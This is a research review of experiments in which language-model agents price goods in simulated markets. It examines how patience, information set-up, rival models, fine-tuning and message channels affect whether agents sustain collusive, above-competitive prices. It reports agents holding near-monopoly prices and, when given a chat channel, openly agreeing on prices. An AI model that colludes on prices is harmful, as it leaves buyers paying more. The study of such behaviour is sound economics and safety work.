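Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 percent above 1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. But adding sellers lowers the competitive price, and it raises the monopoly price because buyers have more products to choose from. The table gives both benchmarks for each market, recalculated from the paper's demand formula, and shows how patient the sellers would need to be to sustain the monopoly price.

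| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Final price | Reported rise | Share of the gap | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 100% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 42% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 26% | 0.62 |

After the correction, adding sellers appears to do less to restore competitive prices. Four sellers charged 23 percent more than the competitive price for four sellers, and two sellers charged about the same percentage above theirs. With five sellers, the price was still a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, rather than 3 percent above the competitive price. That figure is an underestimate, because the five agents never settled on a price and Keppo and colleagues report the lowest of their final prices, averaged over the runs.

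The three-seller result is the most striking because the agents reached the monopoly price exactly. This may be a coincidence, since that price is $2.00 and language models tend to choose round numbers. One agent's stated reason for staying at $2.00 was that it matched competitors' prices and avoided fluctuations. With a slightly different unit cost, the same tendency might have left prices well below the monopoly price or above it.

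The agents' discount factor of 0.95 was far above every threshold in the last column, so a lack of patience can't explain the drop with four and five sellers. Five sellers could have sustained 2.10 if they had found a way to settle on it. Settling on a price without talking gets harder as the group grows, and Green and colleagues said folk theorems leave open how sellers first do this. The agents' explanations changed in line with the drop, from confident price-matching with three sellers to worry about undercutting with five.

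Prices also took longer to converge with more sellers, from 195 periods with two to 208 with three and 542 with four. Part of this increase comes from the stopping rule, since five prices are less likely than two to stay within 5 percent of each other. The rule also doesn't measure collusion, since the short-sighted pairs met it after 159 periods, sooner than the patient pairs.

### Standard software on identical goods

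Differentiated products soften competition, so silent sellers might do worse when buyers see no difference between their products. Bichler and colleagues tested this in a market where the cheapest seller gets all 1,000 customers and sellers tied for cheapest share them. Each unit costs sellers 0.10 and buyers pay at most 0.36, so the monopoly price is 0.36. Most sellers choose from 21 prices, 0.013 apart.

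When two sellers both charge 0.36, each earns 130 a period. If one drops its price one step to 0.347, it takes every customer and earns 247. Undercutting raises a seller's profit at every price above 0.126. At 0.126, a seller earns 13 whether it shares the market or undercuts. The competitive region for two sellers is therefore the three lowest prices: 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

As a baseline for ordinary pricing software, seven standard learning algorithms played each other and copies of themselves, in 28 pairings, for 10 million periods. Some were bandit learners, which learn only from the profit of the price they just charged. Others had full information, meaning they see the rival's price and calculate what every possible price would have earned. Prices ended in the competitive region in 25 of the 28 pairings.

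The exceptions involved two algorithms, UCB and PPO. UCB is a bandit method that gives extra credit to prices it has seldom tried, and two copies of it stayed near the ceiling at 0.343. One likely reason is that two copies of a mechanical rule try the same prices at the same moments, like the linked errors in spontaneous coupling. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that aims at total reward over time. Prices ended above the competitive region when it faced UCB or one of the full-information learners, but became competitive in its five other pairings, including the one with its own copy, so a long-run goal is not enough to produce high prices.

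### The same model with two set-ups

Bichler and colleagues then gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the same market in two set-ups. The first closely follows Fish and colleagues. In every period, the agent reads the raw record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices, and names one price. In the second, the agent decides only every 25 periods. It reads a summary of how each of its own prices has done, without the rival's prices, and returns probabilities for the 21 prices. A program draws the prices for the next 25 periods from those probabilities. This set-up is cheaper to run because 2,000 periods take 80 decisions per agent instead of 2,000.

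Two raw-history agents kept prices high, even though either could nearly double its profit for a period by undercutting. Buyers kept only 15 percent of the total gains from trade, which corresponds to an average selling price of about 0.32. Two summary agents quickly lowered their prices to the competitive range, leaving buyers 95 percent of the gains at an average price of about 0.11. The summary agents' neutral prompt doesn't explain their lower prices, because a version that updated every 50 periods and used P1, the instruction that produced the highest GPT-4 prices, also became competitive.

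To find out which feature mattered, the researchers went back to the logit market and changed the raw-history agent's set-up in steps, running each version five times. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the original agents scored between 0.92 and 1.01. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left the score about the same. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved it, as did replacing the raw history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. The complete set-up with updates every 50 periods scored 0.13.

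With raw histories and visible prices, at least 96 percent of the agents' notes discussed the rival, including how it might respond, how to avoid a price war and when to undercut. With summaries and hidden prices, 3 to 6 percent did, and most of the others were about which of the agent's own prices had worked. Because notes are unreliable evidence of how a model sets its prices, Bichler and colleagues also built a simple program to imitate the summary agent without representing the rival. It keeps much of its previous price mix, favors prices that recently made money, avoids prices above its current favorite and occasionally tries one slightly higher. In the agent's place, it came within 0.020 of the agent's final price on average, closer than any other mechanism they tried.

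The summary agent thus probably drifts toward low prices mainly because they produce sales, rather than because it chooses to compete. When it charges too much in a market like this, it sells nothing, and it has no record showing that its rival undercut it.

Slow updating could have a similar effect. If a rival can respond to a price cut only after 25 periods, the cheater keeps its extra profit until then. In this market, that delay raises the minimum discount factor needed to hold prices at the ceiling from about 0.47 per period to about 0.97. The experiments support the role of information more than that of timing, but a firm whose agent rarely updates its prices is less able to punish price cuts.

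### Who earns more

A firm will switch to a language model only if the model earns more than the firm's existing software. Bichler and colleagues paired the summary agent with each of four standard learners, running each pairing ten times for 2,000 periods. The agent took 71 to 72 percent of the combined profit in every pairing. It did so by undercutting, and was the cheaper seller in 57 to 60 percent of late periods. The standard learners were still experimenting then, since markets made up only of such learners typically need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

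The raw-history agent also did well against slow learners, though the evidence is a handful of single runs. It took 63 percent of the profit against Exp3, a bandit method. It also faced a simple rule that reacts only to its own sales, raising its price after a sale and lowering it after a period without one. The agent matched the rule's price from period 3. Each tie counted as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price, and the agent only had to keep matching it for both to reach the ceiling in period 21.

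Opponents that learned faster removed this advantage. A full-information learner priced one or two steps below the agent's high prices and took 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 periods the agent stopped setting high prices, and both sellers' prices fell to about 0.19. So language models are attractive to sellers partly because many rivals learn slowly, and the gain may shrink as rivals improve.

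### Setting a high price and letting others undercut it

Two firms may well use the same model in different ways, and the result isn't an average of the two set-ups. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history agent with a summary agent that also updated in every period, and let each see the other's prices. After about 45 periods, both raised their prices to the top of the range. In the last 100 periods, the raw-history agent always charged 0.36. The summary agent matched it two-thirds of the time and undercut it by one step the rest of the time, taking the whole market.

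The summary agent earned about 169 a period and its rival, which held its price fixed, earned about 87, a split of 66 to 34. The rival would have earned at most 13 in the competitive region, so it has good reason to tolerate occasional undercutting if the alternative is a price war. The summary agent also has good reason to undercut only occasionally.

When the researchers hid the rival's prices from the summary agent, the pattern became a cycle. The raw-history agent repeatedly returned to a high price, and the summary agent, guided only by its own sales, followed it up from below. Occasionally the raw-history agent briefly undercut its rival to win back customers, then raised its price again. Bichler and colleagues call this "anchor-and-harvest", in which one agent sets or restores a high price and prices just below it capture the demand. The average selling price was 0.26, lower than the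 0.356 in the run with visible prices but still about twice the top of the competitive region. The summary agent took 71 percent of the profit despite having less information.

Hiding rivals' prices lowered prices between two copies of a similar agent but had much less effect when one seller kept leading prices upward. Keppo and colleagues suggest that limiting firms' access to competitors' data could help curb algorithmic collusion. This would work less well if a single well-informed seller can lead the others to higher prices through its effect on their sales.

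Adding sellers didn't reliably bring back competitive prices here either. Prices fell to the competitive region or very close to it in two mixed markets, one with one raw-history agent and two summary agents, the other with two raw-history agents and one summary agent. A market of three raw-history agents averaged 0.26. Four raw-history agents failed several times to hold a high price, then from period 74 all charged 0.36 and split the profit equally, even though any one of them could have nearly quadrupled its profit for a period by lowering its price one step. Each market was run only once, for 300 periods, so the four-seller result may be luck, but it differs from the DeepSeek experiments, where four sellers got less than halfway to monopoly.

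Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for these patterns, and they didn't force price cuts to see whether the agents would retaliate. They do show that a regulator, or the firm itself, can't learn whether Gemini 3 Flash will overcharge by testing the model on its own. The same model left buyers with 15 percent of the gains or 95 percent, depending on choices that a programmer might make to save money on model calls or to keep the prompt short. A firm that connects its agent to a live feed of competitors' prices could move from the 95 percent outcome towards the 15 percent one without changing the agent's instructions.

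## How much comes from repeated play and how much from shared training?

Most pricing experiments use copies of one language model as the competing sellers, so the sellers have the same training, and usually the same prompt and kind of notes. Two copies might keep prices high because each reacts to what the other charged last period, or because they make the same choices without reacting to each other. If shared training is the cause, buyers would be safer when competing firms use models from different vendors. Repeated play would instead put buyers at risk wherever two capable agents watch each other's prices, whoever built them.

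### Three explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation for collusion comes from repeated-game theory, in which each agent responds to the other's past prices. This works only if the sellers will interact again and can see each other's prices, but they don't have to be alike.

Shared dispositions could also produce matching prices. A model that tends to choose round numbers and avoid price wars might settle near $2.00 in almost any market, and a second copy would do the same. The two prices would match even if neither seller knew the other existed.

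A third possibility is superrational reasoning, a term the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced in the 1980s. A superrational player reasons that an identical player facing the same problem will reach the same answer. In the two-firm market, two copies that are sure to choose alike will end up charging the same price. Each earns 0.223 if both charge 1.47 and 0.337 if both charge 1.92, the most profitable shared price. Each would therefore choose 1.92, even in a market that opens only once.

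The rival doesn't have to be a perfect copy. Suppose a seller can charge only 1.47 or 1.92 and believes its rival will make the same choice as it does with probability r. The high price then earns 0.337r + 0.118(1 − r) on average, and the low price earns 0.223r + 0.368(1 − r). The high price is better when

r ≥ (0.368 − 0.118) / (0.337 − 0.118 + 0.368 − 0.223) ≈ 0.69

Many decision theorists reject this argument because the seller's choice has no causal effect on the rival's, and 1.47 earns more whichever price the rival sets. Which way a language model reasons is an empirical question.

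| Explanation | Market played once | Sellers run different models | Agent learns that its rival is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to past prices | Competitive price | Prices can stay high | No change |
| Shared dispositions | Same habits, same price | Prices depend on which models meet | No change |
| Superrational reasoning | Monopoly price | Prices fall as the models become less alike | Prices rise |

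These explanations can combine. How strongly a model reacts to a price cut is itself a disposition, and two copies will share it.

### Copies with no future

Short-sighted copies of the DeepSeek model charged the competitive price while patient copies kept prices high, so sharing a model isn't enough.

As a check before their main runs, Keppo and colleagues also tested the model in a market played once. They gave it the demand formula, and it came within 5 percent of the competitive price. A model that always charged high prices would have failed this test, although the formula may have prompted the tested model to calculate instead of guessing.

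The short-sighted pairs' low prices are not evidence that the agents couldn't reason superrationally. Superrational copies would charge 1.92 however little they cared about the future, but an agent can't reason about an identical rival unless it has some idea that its rival is identical. Fish and colleagues' agents had no hint that their rival was a machine. For the same reason, their high prices are not evidence that they reasoned about copies of themselves.

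### Four vendors in one market

Lee ran the most direct test of what happens when sellers use different models. Four firms sold in the logit market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were the cheapest that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered in September 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), and Lee set each to the lowest reasoning level its provider allowed. The results may not carry over to the same companies' strongest models.

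Of the eleven market compositions, four had the same model at every firm, six had two firms on one model and two on another, and one had all four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 periods. Every agent received the same shortened version of P1, a table of the last 20 periods, and the plan and insight it had written the period before, each at most 40 words.

In the same-model markets, Claude firms captured 79 percent of the extra monopoly profit over the last 50 periods, Gemini firms 72 percent, DeepSeek firms 24 percent and GPT firms none. Four copies of GPT-5 nano are as alike as four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the similarity between competing models does not explain the difference.

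The table compares each mixed market with the average of the same-model markets it draws on. A run counts as settled if any firm changed its price in at most five of the last 50 periods.

| Market | Collusion index | Average of the same-model markets | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
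| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| All four models | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Mixing vendors did not reliably lower prices or profits. The index averaged 0.31 across mixed runs and 0.40 across same-model runs, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.38). When markets containing GPT are excluded, mixed markets averaged 0.66 and same-model markets 0.58. The most collusive of the eleven compositions was the mix of Gemini and Claude, which together captured 92 percent of the extra profit and left customers as badly off as under a monopoly.

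The market with all four models is the main exception. Its index was about 0.4 below the same-model average in both batches of ten runs, and half of its runs ended near the competitive outcome. Diversity may explain this, but the presence of GPT may too, since GPT kept nearly every market it joined from settling. A market with three stable models from different vendors would help separate the two explanations, but Lee didn't include one. The other mixing effects are less certain, and none of the permutation tests remains significant after correction for seven comparisons. The result for Gemini and GPT changed sign between the two batches.

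### The first price and the last

The effect of shared training is easiest to see in the first period, when an agent has no history to respond to. All 220 Gemini firms opened at a price of 3.00 and all 220 Claude firms at 2.50, even though Lee kept the models' usual sampling randomness. Opening prices varied among GPT and DeepSeek firms, averaging 1.87 and 2.74 respectively.

Copies of Gemini or Claude therefore start at the same price without any coordination. The prompt probably also affects that price. It allows prices between 0 and 5, and Claude opens at exactly the middle of that range. Copies given a different range might match just as exactly at a different price.

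Starting at the same price can hurt the sellers. In 4 of the 20 Gemini-only runs, all the firms stayed at 3.00 to the end. At that price each earned about 0.034 a period, less than half of the competitive profit of 0.08. Any one of them could have cut its price to about 1.79 and earned 0.54, roughly sixteen times as much. In their notes, the agents describe this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm has a reason to leave. Superrational copies would have chosen 2.05, and sellers who understood their market and feared retaliation would have had no reason to keep such an unprofitable price. The firms seem to have started at the same price, seen the others charging it, and taken that as a reason to stay.

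But if dispositions explained everything, a model would end at about the same price whoever its rivals were. The next table gives the average price of each model's firms over the last 50 periods, grouped by rival model.

| Model | With copies of itself | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | – | 2.09 | 1.85 | 2.05 | 1.45 |
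| Claude | 1.91 | 2.07 | – | 1.59 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.53 | – | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| GPT | 2.62 | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.63 | – | 1.36 |

Gemini firms always opened at 3.00 with the same instructions, yet their final prices ranged from 1.45 to 2.29. Only their rivals differed, so the agents must have been responding to their rivals' prices. DeepSeek firms, which undercut one another when they competed only among themselves, charged 0.28 more when they competed with Gemini.

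Responding to a rival's price cut isn't the same as punishing it, since any sensible seller charges less when its rivals do. Most of the responses also came early. In periods 2 to 30, Gemini firms lowered their price in the period after a rival undercut them 51 percent of the time, and Claude firms did so 54 percent of the time. After period 30, those rates fell to 22 and 18 percent. Under a reward-punishment strategy, the threat would remain for as long as the high price lasted. These agents lowered their prices together for a while and then mostly stopped reacting, so the final price depended on where they began and how soon they stopped.

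This account also explains why Gemini raises prices in most of its mixed markets. It opens and stops at higher prices than any other model, and rivals that stop when it does end up near its price. Claude opens lower, and in a market with DeepSeek, early undercutting lowers Claude's price further before it stops.

### The leader earns less

In mixed markets, the sellers that kept prices up did not collect most of the gains. When two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79. Because of that six-cent gap, the DeepSeek firms had a collusion index of 0.87 and the Gemini firms 0.59. Gemini earned more in only one of the 15 runs in which the two models' profits differed noticeably.

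Lee finds that in every pairing, DeepSeek earns more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Among the three models that collude, the one that raises the price most earns the least. Economists have long described this pattern in markets with a price leader, whose followers charge slightly less and take more of the sales. The arrangement lasts because a Gemini firm, once settled, responds to a new undercut only about one time in five.

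Superrational sellers, who expect their rivals to think as they do, wouldn't expect a persistent price gap. The pattern fits one agent with a strong pricing habit and another that has learned to price just below it. Copies can't settle into such stable roles as easily, because they open at the same price and stop reacting at about the same time.

### Rivals that share less

Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version less than half its size. Over ten runs, prices averaged 1.78, or 21 percent above the competitive price, close to the 22 percent for two copies of the larger model. The mixed pair took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for the two copies.

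The paper calls the larger model the leader because it held a steadier price early on while the smaller one experimented, though it wasn't a leader in the sense of the previous experiment. In the run shown, the larger model ended up charging 1.75 and the smaller one about 1.80, which would earn them 0.343 and 0.300. The larger model had settled just below its rival, at a price the rival tolerated.

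This pairing is a weak test of the role of shared training because both models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They differ in size, so the result shows that sellers don't need identical abilities to collude.

Q-learning programs differ much more from language-model agents, because they have no language and no training text. Keppo and colleagues trained pairs of these programs against each other, then matched one with a patient language-model agent for 1,000 periods. The price ended 2 percent above the competitive level when the program had stopped learning and 8 percent above when it kept learning. Prices did not settle in either pairing. In one run, the agent held its price at 1.59 to encourage cooperation, then lowered it to match the program's price of 1.51.

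Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of software can't interpret each other's signals. But Q-learning programs lose most of their collusion with any unfamiliar partner, even another Q-learning program. The ones Keppo and colleagues used may also have been poorly trained. Their rate of random exploration fell so quickly that each would have tried only about 250 random prices, while the table in the original study by Calvano and colleagues has 3,375 cells. The low prices may therefore be due more to the Q-learning programs being poor partners than to their being a different kind of software.

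In contrast, the simple sales-following rule that Bichler and colleagues tested, which also had no training text, climbed to the price ceiling alongside a Gemini agent. That was a single run against an unusually cooperative opponent, but it shows that a language model can reach a high price without a rival of similar background, as long as the rival's behavior makes high prices profitable.

The same lack of effect appears when firms choose quantities. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the two-product Cournot market with three models from different vendors, in pairs of copies and in mixed pairs, with 15 runs of each. They graded each run from 0 (no more specialisation than competition predicts) to 4 (severe market division).

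| Same-model pair | Average grade | Mixed pair | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Mixed pairs have an average grade of 3.22 and same-model pairs 2.98. Grades vary by about one point from run to run, so the 0.24 gap is well within chance. The two models that divided the market least when each faced its own copy had the highest average when paired with each other. However, the grade measures specialisation, so the firms' cost differences could explain high grades in both kinds of pair.

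### German petrol stations

Field evidence on this question comes from older pricing software, not language models. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) compared local markets in Germany that had two competing petrol stations. Lee reports that profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

The rise in margins only when both stations adopt pricing software is hard to explain if each program simply tends to charge too much, because a single adopter's margin would then rise too. It fits better with margins that depend on the two programs responding to each other. Keppo and colleagues take the finding as a sign that firms may need similar algorithms to coordinate. But two stations that both use software don't necessarily use the same software, and adoption by both could matter just because both can then react quickly.

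Lee also cites work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which one firm's faster pricing technology raises prices for all sellers. This suggests that firms don't need equally fast software, and that similarity matters less than the ability to react. The stations also chose whether to adopt pricing software, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

### Changing the training

The comparisons between vendors can't show which part of a model's training affects its prices, because their models differ in many ways. A cleaner method is to change one model's training slightly and put the original and the changed version in the same market. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*.

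Researchers fine-tuned two versions of a model, which means they continued the finished model's training on a small set of new examples. The examples were 400 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One version learned to answer as a self-interested player would. The other learned to balance self-interest against a Kantian concern for what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Neither set of examples involved prices.

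The researchers then placed pairs of agents in the standard two-firm market, using the instructions from Fish and colleagues, with at most three runs of 300 rounds for each pairing and instruction. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds. The competitive price is 1.473.

| Sellers | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two unchanged GPT-4o agents | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.726 | 1.475 |
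| Two Kantian agents | 1.639 | 1.436 |
| One self-interested, one Kantian | 1.656 and 1.683 | 1.483 and 1.490 |

Training on a few hundred examples from a different game lowered prices under both instructions. Under P1, the unchanged agents priced 81 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, compared with 56 percent for the self-interested agents and 37 percent for the Kantian agents. This is direct evidence that training affects a model's prices when the market and the instruction stay the same. Because there were so few runs, the ordering is more reliable than the exact figures.

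The instruction still mattered more than the fine-tuning: switching from P1 to P2 lowered the unchanged agents' price by 0.31, while the largest effect of fine-tuning was 0.20. Under P1, the mixed pair's price fell between those of the two same-type pairs, a simple averaging of dispositions that didn't occur in Lee's markets.

The Kantian agents may be a poor test of superrational reasoning, even though both ideas ask what happens if the other player does the same. In the usual formula, from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, a Kantian player gives some weight to the payoff it would receive if its opponent copied its choice. A seller that gave this payoff all the weight would charge the monopoly price, and two sellers that weighted it equally with their ordinary profit would charge about 1.71. The formula therefore predicts prices above the self-interested level, but the fine-tuned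 agents' prices moved in the opposite direction.

Lu and colleagues regard the low prices as consistent with a preference for outcomes that everybody could share. That interpretation works if "everybody" includes the customers, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has no customers, and nothing in the formula protects them. The model may have learned a general idea of fairness from its examples instead of the calculation behind them. In either case, these agents had no information about who their rivals were, so their prices are weak evidence of how a model would treat a rival it knew to be a copy of itself.

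### Where the fear of price wars might come from

Fish and colleagues showed that a note about avoiding price wars raises GPT-4's prices. GPT-4 wrote such notes without being prompted to, so they likely come from its training. Many people also think price wars should be avoided. Fish and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Huffman and Liu in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while managers with weaker skills favored undercutting and overestimated what it would earn. A model trained on a lot of business advice would probably pick up the same caution about price wars, and so would a competitor's model trained on much of the same material.

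Shared training could matter even when the models come from different vendors, because they don't share weights but have learned from much of the same text. This could also explain why mixed pairs often reach high prices as easily as copies of one model do.

The role of shared training is still a conjecture. Fish and colleagues say they don't know what in the training makes the agents cautious, and that tracing an output to particular documents is an unsolved problem in computer science. Keppo and colleagues also leave open whether their agents work out how to coordinate or retrieve the method from their training data.

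In Lee's experiment, the phrase "price war" appeared in the notes of DeepSeek agents in 53 percent of periods, Gemini agents in 26 percent, and Claude and GPT agents in about 4 percent. Claude had the most collusive same-model markets, while DeepSeek agents often ended near the competitive price. An agent may well write more about price wars when it is in one, but the counts give no reason to think that the models that mention price wars most are the ones that avoid them.

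Fish and colleagues also suggest that models may learn to price collusively from academic papers and court cases about collusion. If so, new antitrust cases against pricing software would add to the training data and make later models more collusive. The *EconEvals* scores don't fit this well, because each company's newer model priced closer to the competitive level than its older one. In a separate experiment, however, GPT-5.2 priced well above that level. A researcher could test the idea directly with Lu's method, by fine-tuning one copy of a model on articles about price wars and another on equally long articles about something else, then comparing their prices.

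### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether a rival's reactions keep an agent's price high by using data they already have. They would replay the prices that a seller charged in a finished run, period by period, to a new agent that believes it faces a live competitor. The recorded prices can't react, so the agent can undercut them without retaliation. An agent that holds back because it expects retaliation should eventually notice this and undercut. If the recorded seller charges 1.80, the most profitable price for the agent is about 1.61. If the agent still settles near 1.80, as it did against a live rival, then the live rival's reactions weren't what kept its price high.

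Researchers have usually varied the model or the prompt, but not both. Fish and colleagues gave copies of GPT-4 different instructions, and Lee gave different models the same instruction. Real competitors may differ in both. With two models and two instructions, there are four kinds of agent and ten possible pairings, including each kind with itself. Running all ten would show whether sellers that share neither a model nor an instruction still reach high prices, and whether a shared instruction can have the same effect as a shared model. The second question matters because firms can copy a popular prompt more easily than they can coordinate on a vendor.

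To test superrational reasoning, an experimenter has to tell the agents who their rivals are. Lee's prompt mentions four firms but not who or what sets their prices, and the prompt of Keppo and colleagues gives only the number of sellers. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) studies self-recognition among language models in a repeated public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot. In a pricing version, experimenters could tell some agents that a human manager runs the other firm, others that a different company's model does, and others that an exact copy of themselves does.

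Experiments should vary what agents are told about their rivals independently of who those rivals are. If copies charge more only when they believe they face copies, the belief is responsible. If they charge the same whatever they believe, and more than different models do, their similarity is the cause. An agent might read "you are playing against yourself" as a hint to cooperate, and telling it that its rival is a copy of some other model would help control for that.

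The strongest version of this experiment would be a market that opens once. Each agent would receive the demand formula, learn that there is no second period, and name one price. Keppo and colleagues have done this with one small model, judging by their description without telling the agents anything about the rival's identity. Lee's first-period prices aren't equivalent, because those agents knew that more periods would follow and didn't know the demand formula. In a one-period market, an agent that prices high only for fear of retaliation should charge 1.47, because its rival can't retaliate. An agent with a habit of high prices might still charge too much, whoever the rival is. Only an agent that reasons about its own copy has a reason to charge 1.92 when it learns that it faces one and 1.47 when it learns that it doesn't.

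## How much does a message channel add?

Sellers that can't communicate have to infer from prices alone what a rival is aiming for and how it will respond to a price cut. With a message channel, one can propose a price of 1.92 and the other can agree, but either still gains by undercutting, and no court will enforce the agreement. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, point out that repeated-game theory therefore often allows the same outcomes whether or not firms talk, while competition law treats talk as decisive.

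Messages can raise prices only by helping sellers choose among outcomes they could already sustain, or by making each seller more confident that the other will keep its word. Measuring the effect requires running the same market with and without a message channel. Economists have long done this with human subjects and found a large effect. The few teams that have done it with language models got mixed results.

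### Students with a chat window

Fonseca and Normann had 168 students play firms selling an identical good to 300 buyers, each willing to pay up to 100. Production cost nothing, prices were whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price sold to every buyer. The competitive price was therefore 0 or 1, and the monopoly price was 100. Six groups each of two, four, six and eight firms played 29 periods without communicating. They then learned that they could type messages to one another for a minute before each period, and played 24 more periods with the same partners.

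The table gives the average selling price, where the selling price is the lowest price in the group. The last column shows how patient the firms must be to sustain a price of 100, calculated with the formula for identical goods, 1 − 1/n.

| Firms | Price in silence | Price with chat | Rise | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43.2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 0.75 |
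| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54.1 | 0.88 |

All 24 groups charged more once they could exchange messages. Pairs gained least because they were already halfway to the monopoly price, and groups of four gained most. Larger groups had even less to lose by talking, but they found it harder to keep to an agreement.

The eight-firm groups averaged 55.2, which is better than theory predicts. After the twentieth period of each phase, the game continued with a probability of 5/6, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.83. By the formula, eight firms need 0.88, so the threat of a price war shouldn't have been enough to stop any of them from undercutting. Some students may have kept to the agreed price because they had said they would.

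Fonseca and Normann also ran six groups of four in the reverse order. These groups averaged 89.0 with chat and still averaged 67.0 after losing it, compared with 6.0 for the groups that had not yet talked (p = 0.055). Practice doesn't explain this, because groups of four that stayed silent in both halves averaged 2.8 and then 5.7. Prices drifted down after the chat ended, so the effect might have worn off eventually.

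Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a similar comparison with firms that chose quantities, and again found that two firms collude more easily than larger groups when they cannot communicate. They argue that this affects where to look for cartels, because firms that already earn high profits without talking have less reason to risk an illegal conversation.

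The effect of communication on prices also depends on what firms discuss. In *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion*, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2022) had people play firms in groups of three. Every group had a chat window, so the study had no comparison group without one. Groups that faced no penalties discussed prices openly and kept almost perfectly to the price that maximized their joint profit. Indirect hints either had no effect on prices or lowered them.

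Most of the language-model experiments described so far have two sellers, and many of those pairs reach high prices without exchanging messages. If the agents behaved like the students, a message channel would add least in these two-seller markets.

### GPT-4 pairs with and without messages

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, ran an early version of this comparison with GPT-4. Their two firms each have a unit cost of 2, and firm 1 sells

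q₁ = 1400 − 200p₁ + 100p₂

units, with the mirror image for firm 2. The competitive price is 6 and the monopoly price, which they call the cartel price, is 8. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds in detail and averages of older ones, and revised its written strategy every 20 rounds. In the talking version, the agents could also exchange messages up to three times before setting each price. The prompt invited them to discuss any topic and didn't mention prices as a subject.

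Pairs of agents that could not exchange messages settled at prices of about 7. The pair that could exchange them moved close to 8, though this took more than 1,000 rounds. Messages also brought prices into the range between 6 and 8 faster. By the team's definition, stable collusion formed within 50 rounds with messages and only after more than 300 without them.

The difference between 7 and 8 looks like half of the gap between competition and monopoly, but the demand formula gives a different picture.

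| Price both firms charge | Profit per firm | Collusion index | Buyers' surplus | Gain from the best price cut | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,200 | 0 | 6,400 | 0 | – |
| 7 | 3,500 | 0.75 | 4,900 | 112 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 3,600 | 1 | 3,600 | 450 | 0.53 |

The silent pairs had already captured three-quarters of the extra profit. Raising the price from 7 to 8 gives each firm only another 100 a round, about 3 percent, but costs buyers 1,300. Collusion is also harder to sustain at 8, because a firm that undercuts its rival gains four times as much as it would at 7. A seller would want some assurance before raising its price to 8, and messages are one way to get it.

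To see whether the agents still needed the channel once prices were high, Han and colleagues saved the run with messages at round 400 and continued it in two copies. In the copy without messages, prices immediately stopped moving. In the copy with messages, the agents kept trying slightly different prices, often telling each other beforehand, and prices slowly rose towards 8. Messages therefore made prices both higher and more variable, apparently because a firm could experiment without its rival mistaking the change for an attack.

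Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shall We Team Up*, report the same pattern. Silent pairs converged at 7 by about round 400, and talking pairs ended near 8. After a ban at round 400, prices settled between 7 and 8 over the next 200 rounds. This isn't an independent replication, because the 2023 paper's three authors are among the nine on the 2024 paper, and both experiments use the same version of GPT-4, benchmark prices and ban. However, Wu and colleagues ran each setting five times and found the results consistent, whereas the 2023 paper's appendix lists only one talking run and one run with a ban.

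The agents began discussing prices within the first 30 rounds, at first as a broad range and later as an exact figure. When the researchers added an instruction to cooperate, the agents agreed sooner and reached a price of 8 in about 200 rounds. Pairs running on GPT-3.5, which could not price effectively, never settled on a price even with the same channel.

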